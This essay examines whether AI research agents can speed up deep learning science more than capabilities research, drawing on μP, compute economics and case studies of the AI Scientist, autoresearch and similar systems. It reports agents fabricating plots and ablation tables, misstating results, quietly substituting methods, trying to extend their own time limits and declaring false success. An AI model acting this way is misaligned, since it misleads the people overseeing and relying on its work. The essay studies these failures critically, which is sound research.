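Trehan and Chopra's own test comes closer to choosing a research question. They gave eight models the aims and results of a machine-learning paper and asked which of two projects should come next. One was the next step the paper's authors had proposed, and the other was a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders because swapping two options changes many models' answers, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) also notes. The models picked the authors' choice in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In a small pilot, people picked it 61.1% of the time, but they saw only one order, so the figures aren't comparable.

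These results are hard to interpret as a measure of judgement. A rule that picked the option worded more like the paper would have scored 80%, better than any of the models. Trehan and Chopra also don't treat the authors' choices as correct, since a model that disagrees might have the better idea. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly by giving agents a whole open question.

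A better training signal for deep learning science might be whether an explanation led to new predictions that experiments later confirmed, as Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking did. None of these studies uses such a signal, and examples of such explanations would be much scarcer than benchmark scores.

### Can cheap experiments replace judgement?

Researchers need good judgement about which experiments to run partly because they can't afford to run them all. Under a simple statistical model that Bansal and colleagues use, picking the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 rates highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best available idea, while running every idea would achieve all of it. If a hundred runs cost $17, as in the grokking sweep, researchers can afford to run them all, so an agent's choice among them hardly matters.

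This is expensive even with small language models. The 2,653 experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection took an average of about 65 GPU-hours each, and most used models with under 200 million weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $130 per experiment, compared with 17 cents for a run in the grokking sweep.

Trying everything also works only if the agent can recognise success. In a search for lower loss, the best run is the one with the lowest loss. A search for an explanation can work similarly when rival explanations predict different numbers. For example, if one explanation of grokking predicts that the delay will halve and another predicts no change, an agent can run the experiment and reject whichever explanation predicted the wrong result. It could do this for dozens of explanations at once, including some that a busy researcher would dismiss as unlikely. But if all the explanations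 rely on the same faulty measurement, such as the effective rank at grokking, the agent will still select one of them.

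## Why capabilities research might speed up just as much

If agents made deep learning science several times faster but sped up capabilities research just as much, alignment researchers would gain much less than they hope, because they want to understand dangerous systems before anyone builds them. They need differential acceleration, which here means speeding up deep learning science more than capabilities research.

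For example, suppose that at today's pace a useful theory of how deception arises in training is 12 years away, and the first systems that could do great harm by deceiving people are 8 years away. (Both numbers are invented.) If agents triple the speed of both kinds of research, the systems arrive in 2.7 years and the theory in 4, which is still too late.

An equal speed-up also has drawbacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Laws and institutions may not speed up at all, so governments would have less time to respond.

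### The same agents, code and chips

An agent that can run a grokking sweep can also search for a lower loss. The scaffold and GPUs would be the same and the training scripts similar, so only the instructions would have to change. Many research agents already try to improve a score, as in Zhang's system, Karpathy's autoresearch and Xu and colleagues' search for attention designs.

Capabilities research has many ready-made metrics. For example, a developer can measure whether a change to a training script lowers the loss, and can train agents on thousands of such results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating the technical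 execution of alignment research, but that people still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

The two kinds of research also compete for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that compute a company uses for safety research can't also be used to serve customers or build stronger models, both of which bring in money.

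Even agents that worked only on deep learning science would help capabilities research, because some of their findings would make training cheaper. Simon and colleagues want a theory partly because they hope it will bring better performance for the same compute and data, faster training and less hyperparameter tuning. Engineers already use scaling laws to decide how to allocate compute. They also have a rule for the batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training almost unchanged, which helps engineers spread a run over more chips.

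### Maximal update parameterisation

The best-known case is maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of scaling rules that lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it in a large one. The rules specify how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with the network's width, the number of units in a layer.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced this way of tuning, first trained simple image classifiers without these rules, at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The widest network performed very badly or failed to train at all when it used the narrowest network's best rate.

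They explain the problem with a tiny network that has one input x, one output and n hidden units:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

The u weights connect the input to the hidden units, and the v weights connect the hidden units to the output. Under the standard rules, each u starts as a random number of typical size 1, and each v as a random number of typical size 1/√n. The n products have random signs and largely cancel, so before training their sum has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever the width n.

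Now train the network for one step with a learning rate of 1. The gradient for each v is proportional to the matching u, and the other way round, so the weights change like this:

vᵢ → vᵢ + θuᵢ
uᵢ → uᵢ + θvᵢ

Here θ is a number that depends on the training example and the error, but not much on the width. Multiplying out the new products gives several terms, one of which is θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²). Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels and this term is about θn. One step changes the sum by roughly 256θ at a width of 256 and 8,192θ at a width of 8,192, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is far too high for the wide one.

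Dividing every learning rate by n would keep the output bounded, but it would also shrink the change in each u to θvᵢ/n, which is so small in a wide network that the first layer would hardly learn. As the width goes to infinity, the network would behave like the neural tangent kernel, which can't learn new features.

μP avoids this by treating the layers differently. In the tiny network, each v starts at a typical size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. The learning rate for the v weights is divided by n, and the rate for the u weights is multiplied by n. The term that caused the trouble is now about θ at any width, and each u also changes by about θ. Both layers therefore keep learning at the same pace as the network gets wider, and the best base learning rate stays nearly constant.

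The details depend on the optimiser. With Adam, a popular one, the learning rate in the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.002 works best at a width of 256, the hidden layers of a network 4,096 units wide should use 0.002/16 = 0.000125, while the input layer keeps 0.002.

The researchers tested the method on a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights, 168 times smaller, and the whole search took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. With those settings, the large model beat the published scores of the original 6.7-billion model on most of the tests they highlighted, and was comparable overall to a model twice its size. But it also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, which may explain part of the improvement. A test on BERT, an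 older language model, gives clearer evidence. Settings tuned on a version with 13 million weights gave the 350-million version a lower loss than a well-tuned baseline (1.683 against 1.731), and training failed when the researchers copied settings across without μP.

Other developers adopted the method. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) lists Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM as earlier language models that used it. YuLan-Mini's developers turned to it after settings chosen on a model with 50 million weights proved unstable at full size.

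The theory is still incomplete. It describes what happens as networks become infinitely wide, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research has found that μP works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits a 2026 paper with the first formal proof of transfer, which covers only simple linear networks. So engineers were using μP about four years before anyone proved that it works even in a simple case. Capabilities research can benefit from a partial explanation even where a safety argument may need a complete one.

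### How much of the work agents can do

The two kinds of research could still speed up by different amounts, because agents may be able to do more of the work in one than in the other. Suppose agents can do a share p of the work, measured by the time it takes now, and do it s times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If agents can do 60 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, that work takes 6 hours and the other 40 hours stay the same. The whole project then takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster. The shares in this table are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

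| Share of the work agents can do | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The field with more automatable work gains more, and its lead grows as agents get faster. Soon the remaining human work takes up nearly all the time, and the field with less automatable work has twice as much of it.

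If judgement takes up as much of deep learning science as the sceptics think, agents might be able to speed up only 0.6 of the work in the science but 0.8 of the work in capabilities research. With agents ten times faster, the dangerous systems in the earlier example would then arrive in 2.2 years and the theory in 5.5. If the shares were swapped, the theory would arrive in 3.4 years, just before the systems at 3.7.

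The shares will also change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each advance as shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do, but never to zero. Once that share is low, small reductions matter a lot. With agents ten times faster, cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the speed-up from 3.6 times to 5.3 times.

### Compute as a shared limit

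Agents that work ten times faster will also need chips for many more experiments, and there may not be enough. Suppose a laboratory can run only twice as many experiments as it does now, and each discovery still takes as many. Neither kind of research can then go more than twice as fast, so the speed-ups of 2.2 and 3.6 both fall to 2. A shared limit on compute would remove the advantage of having more automatable work.

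Compute would be less of a limit if agents could make up for a shortage by designing better experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the compute limit the best objection to the idea that AI could improve itself ever faster without more hardware, so economists have tried to measure how far thinking can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

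The first model suggests that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies increased research compute per employee by about 2.6%. This number is the elasticity of substitution, and a value above 1 means that compute and researchers can largely replace each other. The second model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and these experiments become more expensive as those models grow. It estimates an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

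The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

They also treat AI research as a single activity, but compute may hold back some kinds more than others. A researcher who studies grokking can buy a hundred runs for $17 and then spend weeks working out what they mean, while a team with a new recipe for training large language models eventually has to try it on a large model. If most deep learning science is like the first case and most capabilities research is like the second, agents would relieve the science's main shortage, which is researchers' time, but not the shortage of compute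 that limits capabilities research. In the example above, capabilities research would stay at 2 while the science reached 2.2 or even 3.6.

This is probably the best reason to expect a relative gain, but it has two weaknesses. First, many of the questions that matter most for safety also require training large models. Second, progress in the science would also loosen the limit on capabilities research. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a parameter for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many. μP saves compute on tuning in this way, and a better theory of scaling could do the same for other decisions.

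### The case for a relative gain

Some alignment researchers have claimed that deep learning science has a defender's advantage, meaning that it helps alignment more than capabilities. They offered this as an impression, with little argument. One reason to believe it is that engineers can improve a model by trial and error without knowing why a change works, but trial and error is much less useful against a model that may be hiding its aims. Alignment research would then need an understanding of deep learning that capabilities research can do without.

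μP shows that the claim can't hold for every finding. It is more plausible for research on how deceptive behaviour arises in training than for research on learning rates. The advantage therefore depends on which questions people give their agents, and the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list include some of both kinds.

A company could also give safety research more compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model that helps estimate how much this would slow capabilities research. In the model, capabilities research starts with 50% of all compute and safety research with 5%, and quadrupling the compute for capabilities research only doubles its pace. If a company doubled the safety share to 10% by taking compute from capabilities research, capabilities research would keep 45% of the compute and about 95% of its pace (√0.9). AI takes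 18 months in the model to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts across science. By the model's equations, moving the compute would add less than three weeks to that time.

If those assumptions are roughly right, a company could double its safety compute with little effect on its position in the race. But the extra compute would help only if safety researchers had good uses for it. The delay is too short to do much good by itself, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from the extra safety research.

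Another option is to let safety researchers use new models first. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. The rule doesn't stop safety researchers from using the model during that time. Amodei said the wait could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 of the company's staff are also moving to safety work.

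Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström optimistically assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days.

*A note about differential technological development* argues against treating relative gains as the goal, such as accepting one unit of capabilities progress in return for two units of alignment progress. Some alignment work can run in parallel, but some has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the last. The note argues that the sequential work is the bottleneck, and that faster capabilities progress leaves less time for it. Much of the appeal of agents is that thousands of them can work at once. To meet this objection, they would also have to shorten the sequential work, perhaps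 by running and analysing each experiment sooner.

### Restraint

Carlsmith takes some comfort in capabilities research having evaluation problems too. An agent can cheat on a performance test or persuade its supervisors to pursue a bad idea. These problems could slow the automation of capabilities research.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that capabilities research might still be inherently easier to automate, because companies can ultimately judge capabilities by something as objective as revenue, while judgements about alignment depend on fallible people. The reader added that a company that fails to make a model more capable loses money but can try again, which it might not be able to do after failing to align a very powerful model. The reader concluded that no amount of work on automating alignment could remove this risk, so society would need norms or laws to slow capabilities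 research.

Carlsmith largely agreed, calling it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate. Carlsmith regards restraint on capabilities as extremely important even if people automate alignment research. On this view, agents can be well worth using for deep learning science, but nobody should count on them to make it outpace capabilities research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants laws that limit the speed of development, including limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* criticises forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is capable enough to do it. If that work depends on institutions that take years to build, a pause at the last moment would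 achieve little unless they already existed.

### What would settle the disagreement

The three views differ partly over facts that researchers can check. Five questions matter most.

1. Does success on tasks with an automatic score carry over to explaining phenomena? If it doesn't, better agents will mainly help capabilities research, which has more of those scores. Kirgis and colleagues think the difference between checkable tasks and open-ended research matters for forecasts of faster AI research, although they note that such research might speed up without agents ever mastering the open-ended kind.
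2. Do agents choose informative experiments? Good choices would make limited compute go further, especially where each run is expensive.
3. Can agents settle open questions, including deciding what evidence would count and when they have enough? If they can, judgement is a smaller obstacle than the sceptics believe. If they can't, people will still have to do the part of deep learning science that takes the most thought.
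4. Are the agents' findings new and reliable? Rediscovering known results adds nothing to the science, and unreliable results take up researchers' time because somebody has to check them. In the speed-up formula, that checking is part of the work that agents don't make faster.
5. Which kind of research is actually speeding up? Companies' figures for AI research as a whole can't answer this. Chan and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was unclear whether safety teams were gaining as much productivity as other teams. They recommend that companies track the two separately, starting with tests of agents on each kind of research and surveys of staff. Randomised trials comparing people with and without AI would also help, but take much more effort.

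## Early systems that tested hypotheses about neural networks

Researchers were automating parts of machine-learning research long before language models could write code. In hyperparameter search, a programmer lists the settings to vary, and a program trains a network with each combination and keeps the one that scores best. Architecture search does the same for the network's design. A search over four learning rates, three depths and three strengths of weight decay would train 36 networks and output the best settings, but it wouldn't explain why those settings scored best or try anything the programmer hadn't listed. Karpathy's autoresearch removes the second limit because its agent can rewrite the training script, but it still only looks for a better score.

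Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tried to automate everything from the first idea to the finished paper. Their system, built by the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI with academic partners, started from a template, a short human-written program that trained a small network and plotted the results. It then went through five steps:

1. A language model read the template and its own earlier ideas, and proposed a new idea with a plan for testing it. It rated the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, then searched a database of papers for anything too similar.
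2. A coding assistant called Aider edited the template to carry out the plan.
3. The system ran up to five experiments, with a two-hour limit on each. If one crashed, Aider read the error message and could try up to four fixes. After each experiment it took notes and planned the next.
4. Aider wrote the paper section by section from the notes and plots, and the system searched for papers to cite.
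5. GPT-4o wrote five reviews, following a major conference's guidelines, and combined them into a score and a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a 2022 conference. Counting accepted and rejected papers equally, it matched the conference's decision 65% of the time, while human reviewers at another conference matched each other 66% of the time. But the automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

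### The grokking template

Of the system's three templates, the one on grokking came closest to deep learning science, because the system could use it to study when and why grokking happens. The other two, on image-style generation and small language models, were mostly suited to improving a score. The grokking template trained a small transformer on four tasks: addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, and combining two rearrangements of five objects. It held out half of the examples, trained for 7,500 steps with three random seeds, and recorded how long the network took to reach high accuracy on the held-out half.

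Lu and colleagues published a list of ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced from this template. Idea 24 was about double descent, in which the error on unseen examples falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. The system planned to train networks of many sizes and see where on that curve grokking occurs. It rated the idea 9 out of 10 for novelty, but then marked it as not novel after a literature search.

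The search was less reliable on idea 11, about how weight decay and another form of regularisation affect grokking. It passed as novel, although researchers had been linking weight decay to grokking since 2022. Idea 33 was to track effective rank, the measure that Truong later found misleading at the moment of grokking. The template's runs would probably have been too short to reveal the problem, because in Truong's arithmetic networks the rank settled long after grokking.

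The scores didn't help in choosing between ideas, because 43 of the first 45 got a 9 for interest. Some ideas also came up more than once. For example, ideas 15 and 46 had the same name and proposed tracking the same quantity.

In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 25 finished papers from 51 ideas about grokking. The automated reviewer gave them an average score of 3.44 and a top score of 5. Papers accepted at the conference average about 6. The run cost about $250, or $10 per paper. GPT-4o finished 13 papers for about $300, or $23 each, well above the $15 that Lu and colleagues advertise. These figures seem to exclude GPU time. Running about fifty ideas took 12 hours on eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $192, or about $8 for each of Claude's papers.

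### What the grokking papers found

One paper compared five ways of choosing a network's random starting weights. This table gives the average number of steps networks took with three of those methods to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out examples.

| Starting weights | Addition | Subtraction | Division | Rearrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2,363 | 4,720 | 4,200 | not within 7,500 |
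| Xavier | 863 | 2,347 | 2,537 | 5,067 |
| Orthogonal | 837 | 1,993 | 1,643 | 4,543 |

Both alternatives clearly beat the default, and Lu and colleagues considered this worth studying further. But the system's abstract contradicted its own table. The abstract said that Xavier consistently outperformed the other methods and that the orthogonal method struggled on some tasks, although the table showed the orthogonal method was the fastest on all four. The automated review praised the "rigorous empirical analysis" and didn't mention the contradiction.

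A second paper gave different layers different learning rates. Accuracy on rearrangements rose from 3.6% to 99.95%, and the three arithmetic tasks took less than half as many steps. But two of the three groups of layers had learning rates two or three times the baseline's, and the system never tried a higher rate for the whole network, so the higher rates alone may explain the gains.

The same paper has a suspicious ablation table, in which three settings all took an average of 7,176.7 steps. The system was limited to five runs per idea and had only two left, so it can't have tested all three settings unless it fitted more than one into a single run. Lu and colleagues report that an early version of the system sometimes invented whole ablation tables.

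The third paper came closest to an explanation, proposing that networks grok when they find a more compressed solution. To measure compression, the system counted the weights larger than 0.01, and the count fell steeply around the time the network generalised. Lu and colleagues found the idea particularly interesting but poorly executed, and noticed that the system had made up one of the plots. The measure is also weak because weight decay was shrinking the weights throughout training, so many could have dropped below the threshold without the solution becoming simpler. The references are also unreliable. For example, the system cited a paper on the optimiser Adam as a study of removing weights from networks.

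A fourth paper reported that altering some training examples, for instance by turning 3 + 5 into 5 + 3, sped up grokking. With a mixture of such swaps and sign changes, the network learned addition in 920 steps instead of 2,363. Lu and colleagues thought the experiments were generally well executed, but the swaps showed the network many of the answers it was supposed to work out. The template treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as separate examples and held out half of all examples, so about half of the held-out sums were swapped versions of training sums.

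Like the earlier weight-decay table, these papers count steps from the start of training, so some of the speed-up may just be faster memorising.

Lu and colleagues listed many other errors. In a paper from another template, the system described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". It also stated which GPU model was used, which it had no way of knowing, and was wrong. Some of its language-model designs scored better because they let the model see upcoming text. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Lu and colleagues compared it to a junior researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked, and advised readers to treat its papers as hints. The system used 2024 models, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what agents can do now.

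### Searching a tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the templates. The new version started from a broad topic, wrote short research proposals while checking the literature, and then wrote the code from scratch.

It also explored several lines of experiment at once, arranged as a tree. Each node held one version of the experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashed, or a model that could read images found a fault in the plots, the system marked the node as buggy. At each step it picked several nodes and gave each a child, which either repaired a buggy version or improved a working one. In a study of grokking, one branch might vary the weight decay while another varied the training set, and a crash in the first wouldn't hold up the second.

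The search has four stages: a working prototype, hyperparameter tuning, the main experiments and ablations. A language model picks the best node at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from that node.

This procedure is more suited to finding a better method than to testing a hypothesis. A system that keeps picking the most impressive results will sometimes pick lucky ones, which can make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. The new version partly guards against this by repeating its chosen experiments with other random seeds.

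### One paper above the threshold

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomed negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance and roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

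The paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system's hypothesis was that a network would do this better if its internal representation changed little from one symbol to the next. It therefore added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (change between successive embeddings)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, on artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Expressions with more complex operators were harder for the network with or without the penalty.

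The developers examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training data. They also found the description of the penalty misleading. The system had applied the penalty to the embeddings of the input symbols, but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden state, which is the LSTM's running memory of its input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden state.

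The penalty only pushes the stored numbers for neighbouring symbols, such as "3" and "+", closer together, which has little to do with how the network combines them. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the hypothesis, and its failure is weak evidence against it.

The bar for acceptance was also low. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of both versions, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). But at most one would get in 22% of the time, so one acceptance out of three isn't clear evidence of below-average work either.

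The developers also picked three of about forty ideas the system had generated, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. They compared this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready, and argued that without the selection the same papers would still have existed, along with many others. They also said they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but if most of the system's papers are poor, someone has to read them all to find the good one.

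The result shows that in 2025 an AI system could run a small study and write it up well enough to satisfy workshop reviewers. It is much weaker evidence that the study's conclusion was right, because conference reviewers rarely check the code. The developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### Criticism from outside

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) contrasted Sakana's bold claims with what they called mixed results. Sakana had announced the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery", and Beel and colleagues pointed out that most readers would think the system was fully functional. Lu and colleagues advised treating the system's papers only as hints, in a long section on limitations in their own paper.

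Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built a simpler system and reported its failures as well as its success. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to paper outline. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The four ideas were chosen after checking their feasibility with the researchers whose papers they were based on. Three of the ideas failed during the experiments or when the results came in. Trehan and Chopra sorted the problems into six types, shown here with an example of each.

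| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | The agent installed a familiar version of a software library after being told to look up the newest. |
| Drifting from the plan | When training ran too slowly, it replaced the method under test with a simpler standard one. |
| Losing track of earlier work | It made up hyperparameters instead of using those in the plan. |
| Declaring success too soon | It called its work the "first ever" in its area, whatever the results. |
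| Too little knowledge of the field | It went on testing an idea when its baseline scored 95% below published results. |
| Poor scientific taste | It tested a hypothesis with a single seed. |

Drifting from the plan is particularly dangerous when an agent is testing a hypothesis. The new code runs and produces plausible numbers, but for a different method. If the agent then writes a confident summary, a person who reads only the summary won't notice the substitution. Trehan and Chopra traced some of the false reports of success to agents that evaluated results from written reports instead of the raw logs.

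The fourth idea became a paper on jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. It tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, could detect them. Researchers already used the measure to detect made-up answers, but the paper reported that it was unreliable for jailbreaks. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors, accepted the paper after three AI reviews, one human review and a check of the code. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions (19%), so it was more selective than Sakana's workshop, although the competing papers were also largely the work of AI.

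Even this project needed people. The agents didn't notice that some of the output was degenerate until a person stepped in, and people worked with Claude Code to tone down the paper's claims.

Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that four ideas are too few to show how common each failure is. They made only one full attempt at each idea, whereas Sakana's developers could choose the best of several. They also changed the system as they went, without controlled comparisons, so it is hard to know which fixes worked.

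### Which faults later systems have removed

In 2026, Yamada and colleagues acknowledged many of the same problems and argued that better models would fix many of them. They ran the AI Scientist with models released at different times, and the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. Larger search trees also led to higher scores. But the updated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, so the trend may partly reflect better writing.

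Trehan and Chopra also expected many coding and debugging problems to disappear as models learned to handle longer tasks, and this has largely happened. They noted that in November 2025 a leading model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could complete tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes half of the time. A year later, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

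Changes to the scaffold have removed other faults. The second version of the AI Scientist needs no template, can inspect its own plots and repeats its main experiments with new random seeds. Trehan and Chopra reduced the loss of earlier work by making the agent keep a settings file and a log of each session. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that could also keep a log and had six days instead of a few two-hour runs.

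Most of the remaining faults don't stop the code from running. Yamada and colleagues still list underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, shallow methods and inaccurate citations, and say it is unclear whether such systems can make great conceptual leaps. Bai and colleagues' 2026 example of validation code that only checked names on a list shows the same weakness. A longer task limit helps an agent finish an experiment, but it doesn't make the agent check whether the penalty is on the right part of the network or whether the test set contains the training data.

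## Research problems with an automatic score

The AI Scientist graded its own papers, and its automated reviewer missed contradictions that a careful reader would catch. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving agents a scored task, which is a research problem where a program scores the result using a fixed measure. Agents now do very well on some of these tasks, even compared with experienced people. It is less clear whether raising a score helps anyone understand why neural networks behave as they do.

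### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch is one of the simplest systems of this kind. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains, the project has three important files. One contains the data preparation and the scoring program, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions in plain English. The agent then repeats four steps:

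1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Score the model on text it did not train on.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise undo it.

The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight. The time limit makes very different designs comparable, but it also makes the best design depend on the GPU.

The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text:

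bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

For example, a loss of 2.77 per token with four-byte tokens gives a score of 2.77 / (0.693 × 4), or about 1.0. Lower scores are better. An agent can't improve this score just by cutting the text into shorter tokens, even though that would lower the loss per token without improving the model.

adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a session of 10.5 hours in which the agent lowered the score by about 2.8%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, so this change may owe more to the time limit than to anything general about language models. Karpathy found the opposite on longer runs with larger models. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record of a related project for training small language models cheaply, reports that the batch size tuned for a 12-layer model was too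 small for a 26-layer one, which did better with twice as much.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. According to nanochat, this cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight GPUs. Luck is an unlikely explanation. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.269 on the deciding benchmark, while seven identical runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of those seven missed the threshold of 0.2565.

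The previous record had cut the time by more, from about 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, mainly by switching to a different training dataset that a human contributor had suggested. An agent using the public version of autoresearch could not have made this change, because the setup does not let it edit the file that contains the data preparation.

Kahn writes that some critics considered autoresearch little more than AutoML, the older automatic searches over settings and designs. Karpathy replied that earlier architecture searches were far weaker, because an agent can write any code, learn from its experiments and use the internet. He also argued that agents could improve "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Finding such a metric is the main difficulty for deep learning science.

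### New designs or better settings

If agents only tune settings, they add little to what AutoML already does. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, tested whether they do more, using 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked for 27 days with up to 16 GPUs. They mostly combined ready-made parts, including six networks for turning video frames into numbers and five for tracking changes over time, with different loss functions and training settings.

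Li then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of design. If every run with one design scored 0.9 and every run with another scored 0.5, the design would explain 100% of the variation. In the 838 experiments Li analysed, the choice of design explained 94% and the settings the other 6%. Li concludes that the agents were genuinely searching for designs.

That doesn't follow, because the 94% mainly describes the task, in which the design matters a great deal. It could be just as high if someone had picked the designs at random. Li found 75% on a second collision dataset using 31 randomly chosen configurations and no agent. The figure also depends on how often each design appears. When Li used ten experiments per design, it dropped to 50%.

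Comparing the agents with random choice is a better test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agents' best score after 50 experiments was 0.985, and random choice reached 0.965. But the agents' 50 experiments came late in the project, after they had seen thousands of earlier results, which gave them a large head start.

Li's account of what went wrong may be more useful to scientists. About 8,975 of the experiments ran with bugs that people later found and fixed. One bug made the program ignore the agents' choice of loss function, so an agent that tried to compare two loss functions was comparing two runs with the same one. Such a bug mostly wastes time when the goal is a better score, but in a scientific study it produces false evidence that the loss function makes no difference.

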